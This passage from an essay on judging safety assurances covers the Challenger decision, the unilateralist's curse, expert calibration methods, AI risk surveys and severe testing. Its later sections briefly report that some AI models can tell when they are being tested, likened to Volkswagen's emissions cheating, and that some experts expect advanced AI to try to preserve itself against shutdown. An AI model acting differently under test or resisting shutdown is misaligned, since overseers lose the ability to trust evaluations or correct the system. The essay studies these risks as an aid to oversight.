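Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' confidence. They may have exaggerated to protect NASA's funding, or they may have sincerely believed their figures, which would mean they were hardly communicating with their own engineers. Vaughan's research supports the view that the managers were sincere, but it differs from the rest of Feynman's account.

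Vaughan began by looking for misconduct. After working through NASA's rules and a large archive of documents and interviews, she concluded that the supposed violations had followed the rules. Managers and engineers had jointly accepted the O-ring damage for years. When a flight came back with a damaged ring, they treated the damage as a possible danger, analysed it, and then reclassified it as an acceptable risk. If the next mission succeeded, that decision became a precedent, and they gradually accepted more erosion. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

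The signals of danger were easy to explain away at the time. Vaughan's *System Effects* describes some as mixed, because a Shuttle flight with damage might be followed by several without. Others looked like freak events, and once damage became common, it seemed normal. Strong words had also lost their force. When Boisjoly warned of "catastrophe" in 1985, he was using an official category that also covered more than 700 other Shuttle parts. As reports moved up through the four levels of review, thick packages of charts and day-long arguments shrank to two pages and ten minutes.

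Vaughan and Feynman disagree about how to judge the people involved. Feynman compared their reliance on earlier flights to Russian roulette, where surviving one shot is little reassurance about the next. Vaughan rejects the comparison because their confidence rested on engineering analysis as well as past success. Feynman thought some of that analysis was poor. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring by a third of its radius. Tests suggested that a ring would fail only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman answered that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the design has failed, even if the bridge still stands.

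Vaughan is probably right about the motives at NASA, and Feynman about the reasoning. The motives matter less to an official outside the agency. If people at NASA would still have believed the vehicle was safe after seeing the same damage in one that was going to fail, their sincerity does not make their belief better evidence of safety.

The night before the launch, the engineers did object. The forecast for launch time was 26°F, and the coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F. In a conference call with NASA, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below that temperature. A senior NASA engineer said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked for a five-minute break, which lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they could see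 that nobody was listening. A senior vice-president then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the managers reversed the recommendation. According to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favour of launching.

Lund told the Presidential Commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening it was trying to prove that the motor would not work. Two of the managers remembered the discussion as calm and rational. The officials with the final say never heard about the objections, and the Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

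Seventeen years later, insulating foam struck Columbia's wing and led to the shuttle's loss. Foam had been coming off for years, and NASA had come to accept that too. A few days after the accident, the Shuttle programme's manager said "We were comfortable with it" and, holding up a piece of foam, doubted that it could have been the cause.

### When any one developer can release

NASA had no rival that could launch a Shuttle. If several developers are building similar systems and each can release one without the others' consent, the public depends on the most optimistic of them. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. If each of N developers has an independent probability p of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the probability that at least one of them does so is

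1 − (1 − p)^N.

With five developers and a 10% chance of error each, this is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With twenty it is 88%.

The curse arises in Bostrom and colleagues' model even though every agent wants only the common good and is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. They describe it as the reverse of Condorcet's jury theorem. As a group grows, its average estimate gets closer to the truth, but its highest estimate, which is the one that leads to a release, rises further above it. Auctions have a similar problem. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

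The weight of a developer's approval depends on how that developer was chosen and what the others concluded. Suppose each of five developers, judging independently, would approve a safe system 90% of the time and a dangerous one 10% of the time. If an official picks one developer in advance and it approves, that approval is 9 times as likely if the system is safe as if it is dangerous. If the official hears only that at least one developer has approved, the ratio falls to about 2.4, because at least one of the five would approve a dangerous system 41% of the time. If the official learns that the other four examined the same system and rejected it, the evidence points strongly towards danger, since one approval and four rejections are 729 times as likely if the system is dangerous as if it is safe.

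Majority voting would nearly remove the problem in this example, since three or more of the five would be wrong less than 1% of the time. Shared errors reduce the benefit. If all five always made the same mistakes, a vote would be wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single developer acting alone. Where a vote is impractical, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each agent ask what the project would be worth if everyone else had judged it less favourably, and become more cautious as the number of agents grows. They also note that a vote among those able to act may be skewed, because people who thought the project a bad idea may never have acquired the ability.

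There are good objections to applying this too widely. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought it wrong to do so. Bostrom and colleagues accept that many important advances came from mavericks, and that unilateral action may have done more good than harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends such action and says people tend to invoke the curse when they want to stop someone else. The same mathematics applies to vetoes. If any of five regulators could veto a safe and useful system, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly doing so, they would block it 41% of the time. The case for restraint is strongest when a mistaken release would do far more harm than a mistaken delay.

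### Testimony against interest

A developer's interest in approving its own systems makes its approvals less informative, but not its refusals. Suppose a strict developer refuses 5% of safe systems and 90% of unsafe ones, so that a refusal multiplies the odds that a system is unsafe by 18. If its interest then leads it to overturn 30% of its refusals, for safe and unsafe systems alike, it still refuses 3.5% of safe systems and 63% of unsafe ones, and a refusal still multiplies the odds by 18. If the developer overrides weak doubts more readily than strong ones, the remaining refusals are even stronger evidence of danger.

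On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol first recommended against launching. That advice carried weight because NASA, its customer, plainly did not want to hear it. Thiokol reversed itself half an hour later, but an official would have expected that under pressure whether or not the booster seals were sound, so the reversal should have taken very little weight away from the original warning.

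AI companies have also made statements against their own interest. The MIRI essay quotes OpenAI's announcement, from around mid-2023, that its existing methods of aligning AI would not scale to systems much smarter than people. It also quotes a 2015 blog post in which Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, doubted that security measures would work against anything except accidental errors. The announcement is the stronger example, because Altman wrote his post before he had OpenAI to protect.

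Warnings can also benefit a company, though. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising its power to investors and customers. The warning may encourage rules that smaller rivals can't afford to meet, or earn the company a reputation for candour that makes its later assurances easier to believe. If a company would issue the same warning whatever it knew, the warning's likelihood ratio is close to 1, like that of a routine assurance.

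This objection is strongest against general warnings about a whole technology, which are easy to make and don't show whether a particular product is safe. It is weaker against a specific admission about the company's own product, such as the higher risk estimate Anthropic gave for Fable 5.1. It is weaker still when a company gives up revenue, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026. A company might do even that for its reputation, but this explanation becomes less likely as the lost revenue grows.

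### What would make an assurance informative

A record of refusals is the most direct evidence that a developer's approval is informative. If one candidate system in five is unsafe, the strict developer would refuse about 22% of candidates, while a developer as lenient as the other expert described earlier would refuse only 8%. Twenty approvals in a row would be about 27 times more likely from the lenient developer than from the strict one. A careful developer might have few refusals because it fixes faults early, so an official should also count the delays and redesigns that its reviewers caused.

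Feynman found one part of the Shuttle programme that worked like this. A separate group tested the flight software as a suspicious customer would, and when it found an error, the programmers investigated how the mistake had arisen. Only about six errors had reached that stage in all the programming for the Shuttle. Feynman rated the system very highly, but managers had begun to suggest cutting back the tests, arguing that they were no longer necessary.

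If developers disclosed internal dissent, an official could better judge what it means when no one objects. A developer could report how many qualified staff it had asked, how many had disagreed, and what would change the dissenters' minds, without naming anyone. Specifics matter because engineers on an experimental vehicle always have worries, and a list of 700 possible catastrophes is of little use to an official. Thiokol's engineers, by contrast, objected to launching below a particular temperature, which anyone could check against the weather forecast.

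Developers can also state their forecasts in advance, so that they can't redefine success afterwards. NASA originally planned to certify an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had run for twice that time without failure. After cracks appeared in the turbine blades of the fuel pump, it set the limit for the blades at 1,375 seconds, the earliest point at which anyone had found a crack, and so dropped the twofold safety margin. Some then argued that a crack wasn't a failure unless the blade broke.

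Nobody can check a forecast of one disaster in 100,000 flights within a working lifetime, but a developer can also predict the smaller faults that would come first. Thiokol had not designed the O-rings to erode, so a forecast based on the design would have been zero erosion. The first eroded ring to come back from a flight would have disproved it.

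## How well do experts judge the risks of systems without precedent?

Engineers who forecast small faults soon learn whether they were right. People become good judges of risk through this kind of feedback, which they can't get for a disaster that has never happened. So an expert on a new technology may be honest, highly skilled and independent of its developer, and still have no reliable way to estimate the technology's most serious danger.

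### Where experience makes people good judges

Much of Daniel Kahneman's work showed how professional intuition goes wrong, while much of Gary Klein's examined people whose intuition works, such as fire commanders. The two psychologists expected to disagree when they compared their views, but they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concludes that people develop skilled intuition only when their environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and they can learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

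Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it, although they couldn't at first explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified cues that had not yet appeared in the medical literature, including a few that are the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

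Long-range political forecasters meet neither condition. Philip Tetlock studied experts' forecasts for many years and found that the experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers did. Kahneman and Klein think the experts failed because large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast.

Feedback can also mislead experts. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which gave them the disease he had predicted. The Shuttle flights that returned safely with damaged O-rings misled NASA in a different way, by making the damage look harmless.

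A person can be an expert in one part of a job and not in another. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at noticing signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A reactor engineer could have years of feedback about pumps and none about meltdowns. Klein observes that engineers usually resist questions outside their competence. Kahneman is more worried about people such as financial analysts, who get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements but very little on their long-term ones, and so become overconfident about both.

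An official can't rely on how sure an expert feels. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together, even if that information is sparse and mostly repetitive. They advise looking instead at whether the environment is predictable and whether the person has had a chance to learn it. Experts have had no chance to learn to predict a catastrophe that has never happened, and the environment is often unpredictable too.

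### What safety experts know that others don't

Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, which an engineer doesn't rely on to calculate when a beam will break. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) looked more broadly at expert estimates of the risk of major accidents, drawing on research in psychology, economics and engineering. They considered three advantages an expert might have: private information, an understanding of causes, and a general talent for forecasting.

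Private information improves experts' risk estimates less than one might expect. In one experiment, insurance underwriters did only slightly better than laypeople at estimating death rates of the kind they used at work. That advantage disappears when nobody knows the answer until later. Experts then have too few past events to learn from, and these may differ from the one in question. When researchers asked for a range instead of a single number, experts gave narrower ranges than laypeople but were no more accurate.

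Experts' understanding of causes is a better reason to trust them. Engineers can model fires, explosions and the loads on a structure because they know the physical laws. Their advantage is greatest when a few laws from one field decide the outcome, and least when nobody is sure what the model should include. For example, it is easier to predict how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet than what governments will do about it. Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgement may deserve special standing, but only on local causes that people understand well.

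There is also some evidence of a general talent for forecasting. Tetlock and his colleagues ran tournaments to find "superforecasters", people who are unusually accurate about events in the next few months or years. But most of the questions were about politics and other news, and Rae and Alexander point out that the winners may simply have known more about current affairs.

The evidence against experts is also fairly weak. Rae and Alexander cite a review of eight studies that compared experts' risk estimates with laypeople's. The studies could show only that the estimates differed, not whose were more accurate. In an influential early study, the "experts" included a geographer, a lawyer and a biologist. It would be fair to conclude that nobody has shown experts to be either good or bad at estimating the risk of rare accidents.

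Better evidence may never be available, because standards for safety-critical systems set target failure rates too low to confirm by observation. Rae and Alexander suggest that an expert who says a system meets such a target is really endorsing the design and the process behind it. An official could treat the number as that endorsement and ask which design features the expert is relying on.

### Do more experts and better procedures help?

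Averaging several experts' estimates usually improves accuracy, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. Suppose a plant will have 100 minor leaks over the next decade. If one engineer predicts 60 and another 150, they are wrong by 40 and 50, but their average of 105 is wrong by only 5. If they instead predict 150 and 250, they are wrong by 50 and 150, and their average is wrong by 100, which is no better than picking one of them at random would be on average. Averaging therefore helps much less when experts tend to err in the same direction.

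The benefits of discussion are less certain. It works well for riddles, where anyone who finds the answer can easily convince the rest. It is harder to show that a risk estimate is right, and a group may settle on the view of its most confident member. Rae and Alexander therefore recommend that a group hear minority views and let its members revise their own estimates afterwards.

Analysts can also get better estimates by making simple changes to how they ask the questions. Experts tend to stick too closely to the first number they think of, and asking for upper and lower bounds before a best guess reduces this. Practice questions with feedback make experts less overconfident. Asking for numbers is better than using phrases such as "medium likelihood", which experts interpret very differently.

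More elaborate methods have much less support. Rae and Alexander mention a survey of maritime accident research that found over thirty papers using expert opinions in Bayesian belief networks, which link many separate probabilities into one model. Most of these papers suggested that the method was more objective or less biased, but none showed that it was more accurate. A paper on another method reported that managers felt more confident, but it also gave no evidence of greater accuracy.

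### When novelty outruns expertise

Aviation has an excellent safety record and detailed methods for finding hazards. In *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty*, McCormick, Graydon and colleagues (2023) argue that these methods depend on what their users already know. Frank McCormick is a retired certification specialist, and his four co-authors work at NASA.

An analyst typically goes through a design part by part and asks what would happen if each one malfunctioned. Suppose a fuel coupling might leak and a duct in the same compartment gets very hot. An analyst who had never heard of fire could record both facts and see no danger. Everyone in aviation knows about fire, but experts have been in a similar position with less familiar hazards. They did not fully appreciate what volcanic ash does to engines until 1982, when an aircraft lost power in all of its engines. They learned that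 certification should treat ice separately from water only after another aircraft lost thrust in both engines, and that water in fuel causes serious trouble within a certain temperature range only after an airliner landed short of a runway.

New parts can create such hazards in an otherwise familiar machine. Boeing's 787 had two battery fires soon after it entered service, and the fleet had to stop flying while engineers reworked the design. McCormick and colleagues think that if the designers and the officials who approved the battery had really understood how it worked inside, they would not have put those hazards in an aircraft.

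Experience with older technology can even mislead experts. Engineers often make a bridge safer by adding material, but they often make software safer by removing code. Hiring more talented people doesn't solve this, because a clever newcomer has no experience of how systems go wrong and a veteran's experience may not apply.

These examples show that good experts can miss the risks of something new, but not how often they do. McCormick and colleagues chose cases in which experts missed something, and many other new features must have caused no trouble. The ignorance was also temporary, since engineers could investigate batteries and ice and find ways to deal with them. But they could do so only because the first failures left evidence to study and an industry that could act on it.

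The NASA group is much more worried about machine learning. The main standard for aircraft software draws on experience with software that reads sensors and moves controls, and it's unclear how its requirements could apply to a system that learns. The group warns that AI could be the most dangerous technology ever to enter US airspace if engineers use it for whatever they can't otherwise solve. In the same passage, they say there is no basis for meaningful predictions about it, so their warning reflects ignorance of the risk rather than an estimate of it. They advise using new technology first where a failure would do little harm, such as in a pilotless crop sprayer over an empty field. That would also begin to supply the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary.

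### Testing the experts

When nobody can check an expert's answer to the main question, analysts may still be able to check the expert's answers to other questions. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, began developing a method for doing this in the 1980s, which is now called the classical model. Analysts have since used it to study nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and the volcano on Montserrat. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) explains how it works.

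The analyst first writes two sets of questions. The target questions are the ones that matter, which nobody can answer from existing data. The calibration questions come from the same field, and the analyst knows the answers or soon will, but the experts don't. In a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention study of food poisoning, one calibration question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

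Each expert gives at least three numbers for every question. The true value should have a 5% chance of falling below the lowest, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one, and a 95% chance of falling below the highest, so the lowest and highest form a 90% range.

The analyst then scores each expert's calibration, meaning how well the stated probabilities match what happens. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about 5% of the true values below the lowest number, 45% in each half of the range and 5% above the highest number. Write pᵢ for these four expected shares and sᵢ for the shares that the expert actually gets. The mismatch between them is

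I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ).

The score, which Cooke calls statistical accuracy, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. With N questions, the analyst finds it by comparing 2N × I with the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose an expert gives a 90% range for each of ten questions. If the true value falls below the range twice, in its lower half four times, in its upper half three times and above it once, the expert scores about 0.31. If the counts for another expert are four, one, two and three, the true value has fallen outside the range seven times, and that expert scores about 0.0001.

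An expert could be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the analyst also scores informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges, and multiplies the two scores. The analyst gives no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a threshold and weights the rest by their combined scores. The analyst sets the threshold so that the resulting panel scores as well as possible.

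Finally, the analyst uses these weights to combine the experts' probabilities for the target questions. The analyst should average the probabilities, not the ends of the ranges. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. On the salmonella question, the average of 48 experts' middle estimates was 533, whereas combining their full distributions gave a middle estimate close to the true 200, with or without weights.

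### Does weighting work?

Experts do badly on these tests. Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies in which 530 experts had answered 580 calibration questions from their own fields. About three quarters of the experts scored below 0.05 for calibration. A well-calibrated expert would score that low less than one time in twenty. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke had examined earlier, the best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst's.

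These differences don't seem to be just luck. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel a thousand times, which should not matter if all members are equally good. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration was higher than in at least 95% of the shuffled versions. By luck alone, we would expect two or three such studies.

It is harder to tell whether weights from one set of questions improve the answers to another. Researchers rarely learn the true answers to the target questions, so they use cross-validation. They calculate the weights from about 80% of the calibration questions, test the weighted panel on the rest, and repeat this for every possible split. Colson and Cooke found that weighting did better than counting all experts equally in 26 of 33 studies. In the larger collection it did better in 42 of 49, which would happen about once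 in 5.5 million tries if weighting made no difference.

Weighted panels did better because their ranges were considerably narrower, and so more informative, not because they were better calibrated. In the larger collection, their calibration scores averaged 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. A perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5.

Cooke invented the model and co-wrote both evaluations, so tests by other researchers matter. Robert Clemen tested 14 studies and found that weighting did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in their first analysis but none in their second, which covered more studies. Cooke replies that their method, which leaves out one question at a time, is biased against weighting.

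A panel's weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets, seven of the 20 experts could each receive anywhere from none of the weight to all of it, depending on which calibration questions the analyst used. The evidence therefore supports the method on average more than it supports any single panel's weights. Still, this evidence is stronger than what Rae and Alexander found for most elaborate methods, and it weakens their case for always using a simple average.

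### No test question resembles the disaster

As Rae and Alexander describe the dispute, Bolger and Rowe think a good score on calibration questions may only show skill at expressing uncertainty. Someone who knows little about reactors but is careful with probabilities could then get more weight than an overconfident reactor specialist. Cooke answers that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and that there is no reason to doubt that good calibration on the test questions carries over to the target questions.

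Cooke's reply is plausible when the calibration questions are similar to the target questions. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*, which applied the model to drug-resistant infections, describes them as closely related. An expert who judges well how common salmonella is in beef may also judge well how common it is in chicken. But no question with a known answer is closely related to the failure of a kind of reactor that nobody has built, or to people losing control of an AI system.

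Experts' estimates of rare risks are also hard to check. Suppose an expert gives each of a hundred unrelated disasters a one-in-a-million chance of happening this year, but the true chance of each is one in a thousand. There is still about a 90% chance that none will happen, so the expert will probably appear to have been right, even though each estimate was a thousand times too low. Ten calibration questions can show that someone's 90% ranges are too narrow, but not whether that person can tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk.

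With such small probabilities, the result also depends on how the analyst combines the estimates. If nine experts put a risk at one in a million and a tenth puts it at one in ten, the mean is about one in a hundred and the median is one in a million. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that experts' single-number forecasts vary widely and that some are wrong by enormous amounts. He also showed with simulations that averages of such forecasts may never converge, however many experts contribute. An official would do better to see all ten estimates and ask the tenth expert why theirs is so much higher.

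### What AI experts say

Surveys of AI researchers have all of these problems, and most don't test the respondents at all. For the best-known survey, in 2023, the research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. Half of them saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

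Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main US association for AI research, declined to answer the survey after reading its questions. Some asked respondents to assume that people would eventually build machines that outperform humans at every task. He thought almost any answer to these could support an alarming headline, and he doubted that most respondents were analysing the risk carefully. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it was important to know whether most researchers were concerned about such a risk, and that at least one survey should ask. Dietterich's objection is a good reason not to treat 5% as a measurement of the risk, but Grace's question is still worth asking.

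The 2023 answers are now mainly of historical interest, because AI has changed so much since. Grace said in July 2025 that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon, in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives more recent figures from a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked them for the probability that AI would cause an event before the end of 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The experts and superforecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or AI errors in critical infrastructure.

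The institute also asked about a far worse catastrophe, in which AI led to the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 5% and 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

People who work on the gravest risks give higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields at a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. People go to such a summit largely because they already consider the danger serious, so their median is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. They also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One respondent put the chance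 of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad.

These medians of 5%, 62% and 25% come from different questions. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, so an expert could, without contradiction, give a 62% chance of a disaster on that scale and a tiny chance of extinction. Quoting one figure without its question can make the same experts seem either alarmed or unconcerned.

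### Why AI experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines the beliefs behind experts' estimates of AI risk. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety and received 111 responses. The respondents' beliefs tended to fall into two clusters. Respondents who saw future AI as a controllable tool were more likely to think that people could always turn off a misbehaving system and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

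77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), safety researchers' average response to the second statement was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

Many respondents knew little about research on AI safety. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Respondents who knew less about these ideas were less concerned. Among those familiar with research on how to supervise systems more capable than people, 15% thought that people could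 always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement with the arguments. This may be true, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about the danger. Familiarity with instrumental convergence also correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that people overstate the risks, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Field also gave each respondent one of four short passages to read, including some that warned about AI, and found no clear change in opinion. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that more information would bring the two sides together.

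The sample was also small and far from random. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. The survey is therefore better evidence that two outlooks exist than of how common each is among experts.

### What an official can take from the surveys

The surveys show no consensus among experts that advanced AI is safe or that catastrophe is likely. An official who hears that "the experts" have no serious worries can therefore reject the claim without deciding which experts are right.

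Low response rates make this conclusion less secure, but probably not by much. If everyone who ignored the 2023 survey thought the danger was negligible, those who gave 5% or more would make up only about 7% of the people invited, few enough for the rest to count as a consensus. But people ignore surveys for many reasons. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, told Scientific American that she hadn't taken part because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers who want her to do more work.

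None of the surveys measures the true risk. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a probability has no authority by itself. It gives the example that if its two writers put the chance of aliens landing within ten years at 80%, readers would ask for evidence before accepting the number. The same argument applies to reassuring numbers. If nobody has a reliable way to arrive at 10%, an estimate of one in a million is unreliable too. An official who ignores all the estimates still faces a risk of unknown size.

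The surveys are also about AI in general. Even with a perfect estimate of the danger from all AI by 2100, an official would not know whether a particular model is safe enough for a particular use. Experts may be better at judging that narrower question, since they may be able to test and understand some of the causes involved.

### Does short-range accuracy help?

If nobody can check forecasts about 2100, an official might give more weight to people who have been right about the next year or two. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel allows a rough comparison of such people with experts, because superforecasters earned that name through accuracy on shorter-range questions. Their median forecast for a major AI disaster by 2050 was 70%, slightly higher than the experts' 62%. These figures don't show that either group is right, or whether the more accurate members of each group worry more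 or less than their colleagues.

Records of forecasting accuracy over decades are rare. *Long range subjective probability* revisited questions that Tetlock asked experts in 1988 and 1997 about national borders and which countries would have nuclear weapons. Some could not be fully settled until 2022. The researchers chose these topics to give forecasters a fair chance, because borders and nuclear status change slowly and rarely, and for reasons that are already partly understood. There are no past catastrophes caused by advanced AI from which to learn the causes, so even an excellent record on borders would be weak evidence of skill at predicting one.

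Short-range forecasts are most useful when people who disagree about the long run also disagree about the near future. Suppose pessimists give a 60% chance that a certain warning sign will appear within two years, and optimists give it 20%. If the sign appears, the odds in favour of the pessimists' view triple. If it doesn't, the odds in favour of the optimists' view double. If both sides expect the same events over those two years, their forecasting records can't help an official choose between them.

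Some of the institute's questions will have answers soon, though one of them tests how well experts understand governments more than how well they understand AI. In mid-2026 the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and 50% by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

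Field's two groups disagree about questions that bear more directly on the danger, such as whether advanced systems will try to preserve themselves and whether people will always be able to turn them off. Experts from both groups could agree on a specific shutdown test, publish forecasts of how the next few generations of models will do on it, and then run the test on those models.

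## What does it show that nobody has refuted a claim of safety?

When experts disagree about a danger and nobody can check their forecasts, supporters of a technology often point out that nobody has shown it to be unsafe. Philosophers call this an argument from ignorance, and it is sometimes sound, though textbooks usually list it as a fallacy. Someone who glances around a small room and sees neither an elephant nor a flea has excellent reason to believe there is no elephant, but has learned almost nothing about whether there is a flea, because a flea is easy to miss.

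Let p be the chance, before anyone looks, that a system is unsafe, and let d be the chance that a search would expose the danger if there were one. Assume that the search never raises a false alarm about a safe system. If it finds nothing, the chance that the system is unsafe is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

The official gives a system a 20% chance of being unsafe, so out of a thousand such systems, 200 would be unsafe. A search with a d of 90% would expose 180 of these, leaving 20 unsafe systems among the 820 in which nobody has found a fault, or about 2.4%. A search with a d of 10% would expose only 20, leaving 180 among 980, or about 18%. In both cases the official could truthfully say that nobody had found anything wrong. The likelihood ratio of a search that finds nothing is 1/(1 − d), which is 10 for the good search and about 1.1 for the poor one.

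Even a good search can't by itself justify a very low estimate of risk. To lower the estimate from 20% to one in a million, the official would need a search with a 99.9996% chance of exposing the danger if it existed.

### What makes a search weak

A search exposes a danger only if somebody looks for it, is able to see it, and reports it. Adding reviewers raises the chance of exposing a danger, though less if they all use the same method. Often, hardly anyone looks. Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This was a small pilot with a single coder, and the true share of papers with such checks could be as high as 28%. Even then, most papers would lack them, so many unrefuted claims in the field may be unchecked.

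Critics may also miss errors because they lack access to the evidence, such as a secret weapon design or test results that a company keeps to itself. People who do find faults may keep quiet, as employees under pressure often do. Outside scientists have little reason to look for faults, since they win more credit for discoveries than for checking other people's safety reports. If reviewers make public only half of the faults they find, d is halved.

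A system may behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests for years because their software recognised the test and turned up the pollution controls. Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested.

Developers can estimate d, the chance that reviewers find a fault that is present, by planting faults. If a developer hides 20 known faults in a copy of its system and the reviewers find 18, d is probably near 90% for faults of that kind. It could be far lower for faults that nobody knew how to plant.

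### Severe tests

The philosopher of science Karl Popper had much the same idea. He held that a theory earns credit for surviving attempts to refute it only if those attempts were serious. Deborah Mayo made this more exact by defining a severe test of a claim as one that would very probably have exposed an error had there been one. In the terms used here, a severe test has a high d. Navaie wants AI researchers to treat every safety claim as a conjecture that has to survive severe tests, and to pay more attention to the few cases in which a system failed than to its average score.

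Popper and Mayo would both have disliked the p in the formula, since Popper denied that evidence makes a theory probable and Mayo objects to giving hypotheses probabilities at all. An official who has to decide can't avoid some estimate of p, but their objection still matters in practice because people often disagree about p and agree about d. After an empty search with a d of 90%, someone who started at 5% should end at about 0.5%, and someone who started at 50% should end at about 9%. They still disagree, but both can see that the search was worth doing.

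A test is severe only for particular faults. A million ordinary runs of a program would very probably expose a fault that appears once in a thousand runs, but they would not test for one that appears only under conditions that never came up. Navaie points out that people can make an effectively unlimited range of requests to a general-purpose AI system, so no finite set of tests could cover them all.

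### When nobody has answered the pessimists

Opponents of a technology make the same argument in reverse when they say that nobody has answered their warnings. Suppose 90% of warnings of some kind are mistaken (p = 0.9). If experts publish good rebuttals to only 10% of the mistaken ones (d = 0.1), then 89% of the unanswered warnings are still mistaken, so the lack of a rebuttal is almost no evidence that a warning is right. If experts rebut 95% of the mistaken ones (d = 0.95), only 31% of the unanswered warnings are mistaken, and officials should start to worry.

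Otto Rössler, a pioneer of chaos theory, warned in 2007 about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that the European laboratory CERN was building near Geneva. He calculated that it might produce tiny black holes, which could grow fast enough to destroy the Earth a little more than five years after the first full-energy collisions. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a critical legal account of the dispute, reports that two major journals rejected his work and that CERN's scientists never formally replied. CERN did arrange for Hermann Nicolai, a physicist at a German institute, to comment. Nicolai called the argument invalid and inconsistent, and CERN put his comments on a website about its environmental record.

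The physics journals carried no reply to Rössler. That was weak evidence for his view, because physicists seldom reply in print to an outsider whose paper the journals have rejected, whether he is right or wrong. The LHC has run at more than 90% of its design energy since 2015 with no sign of the disaster he warned of, which is stronger evidence against his view.

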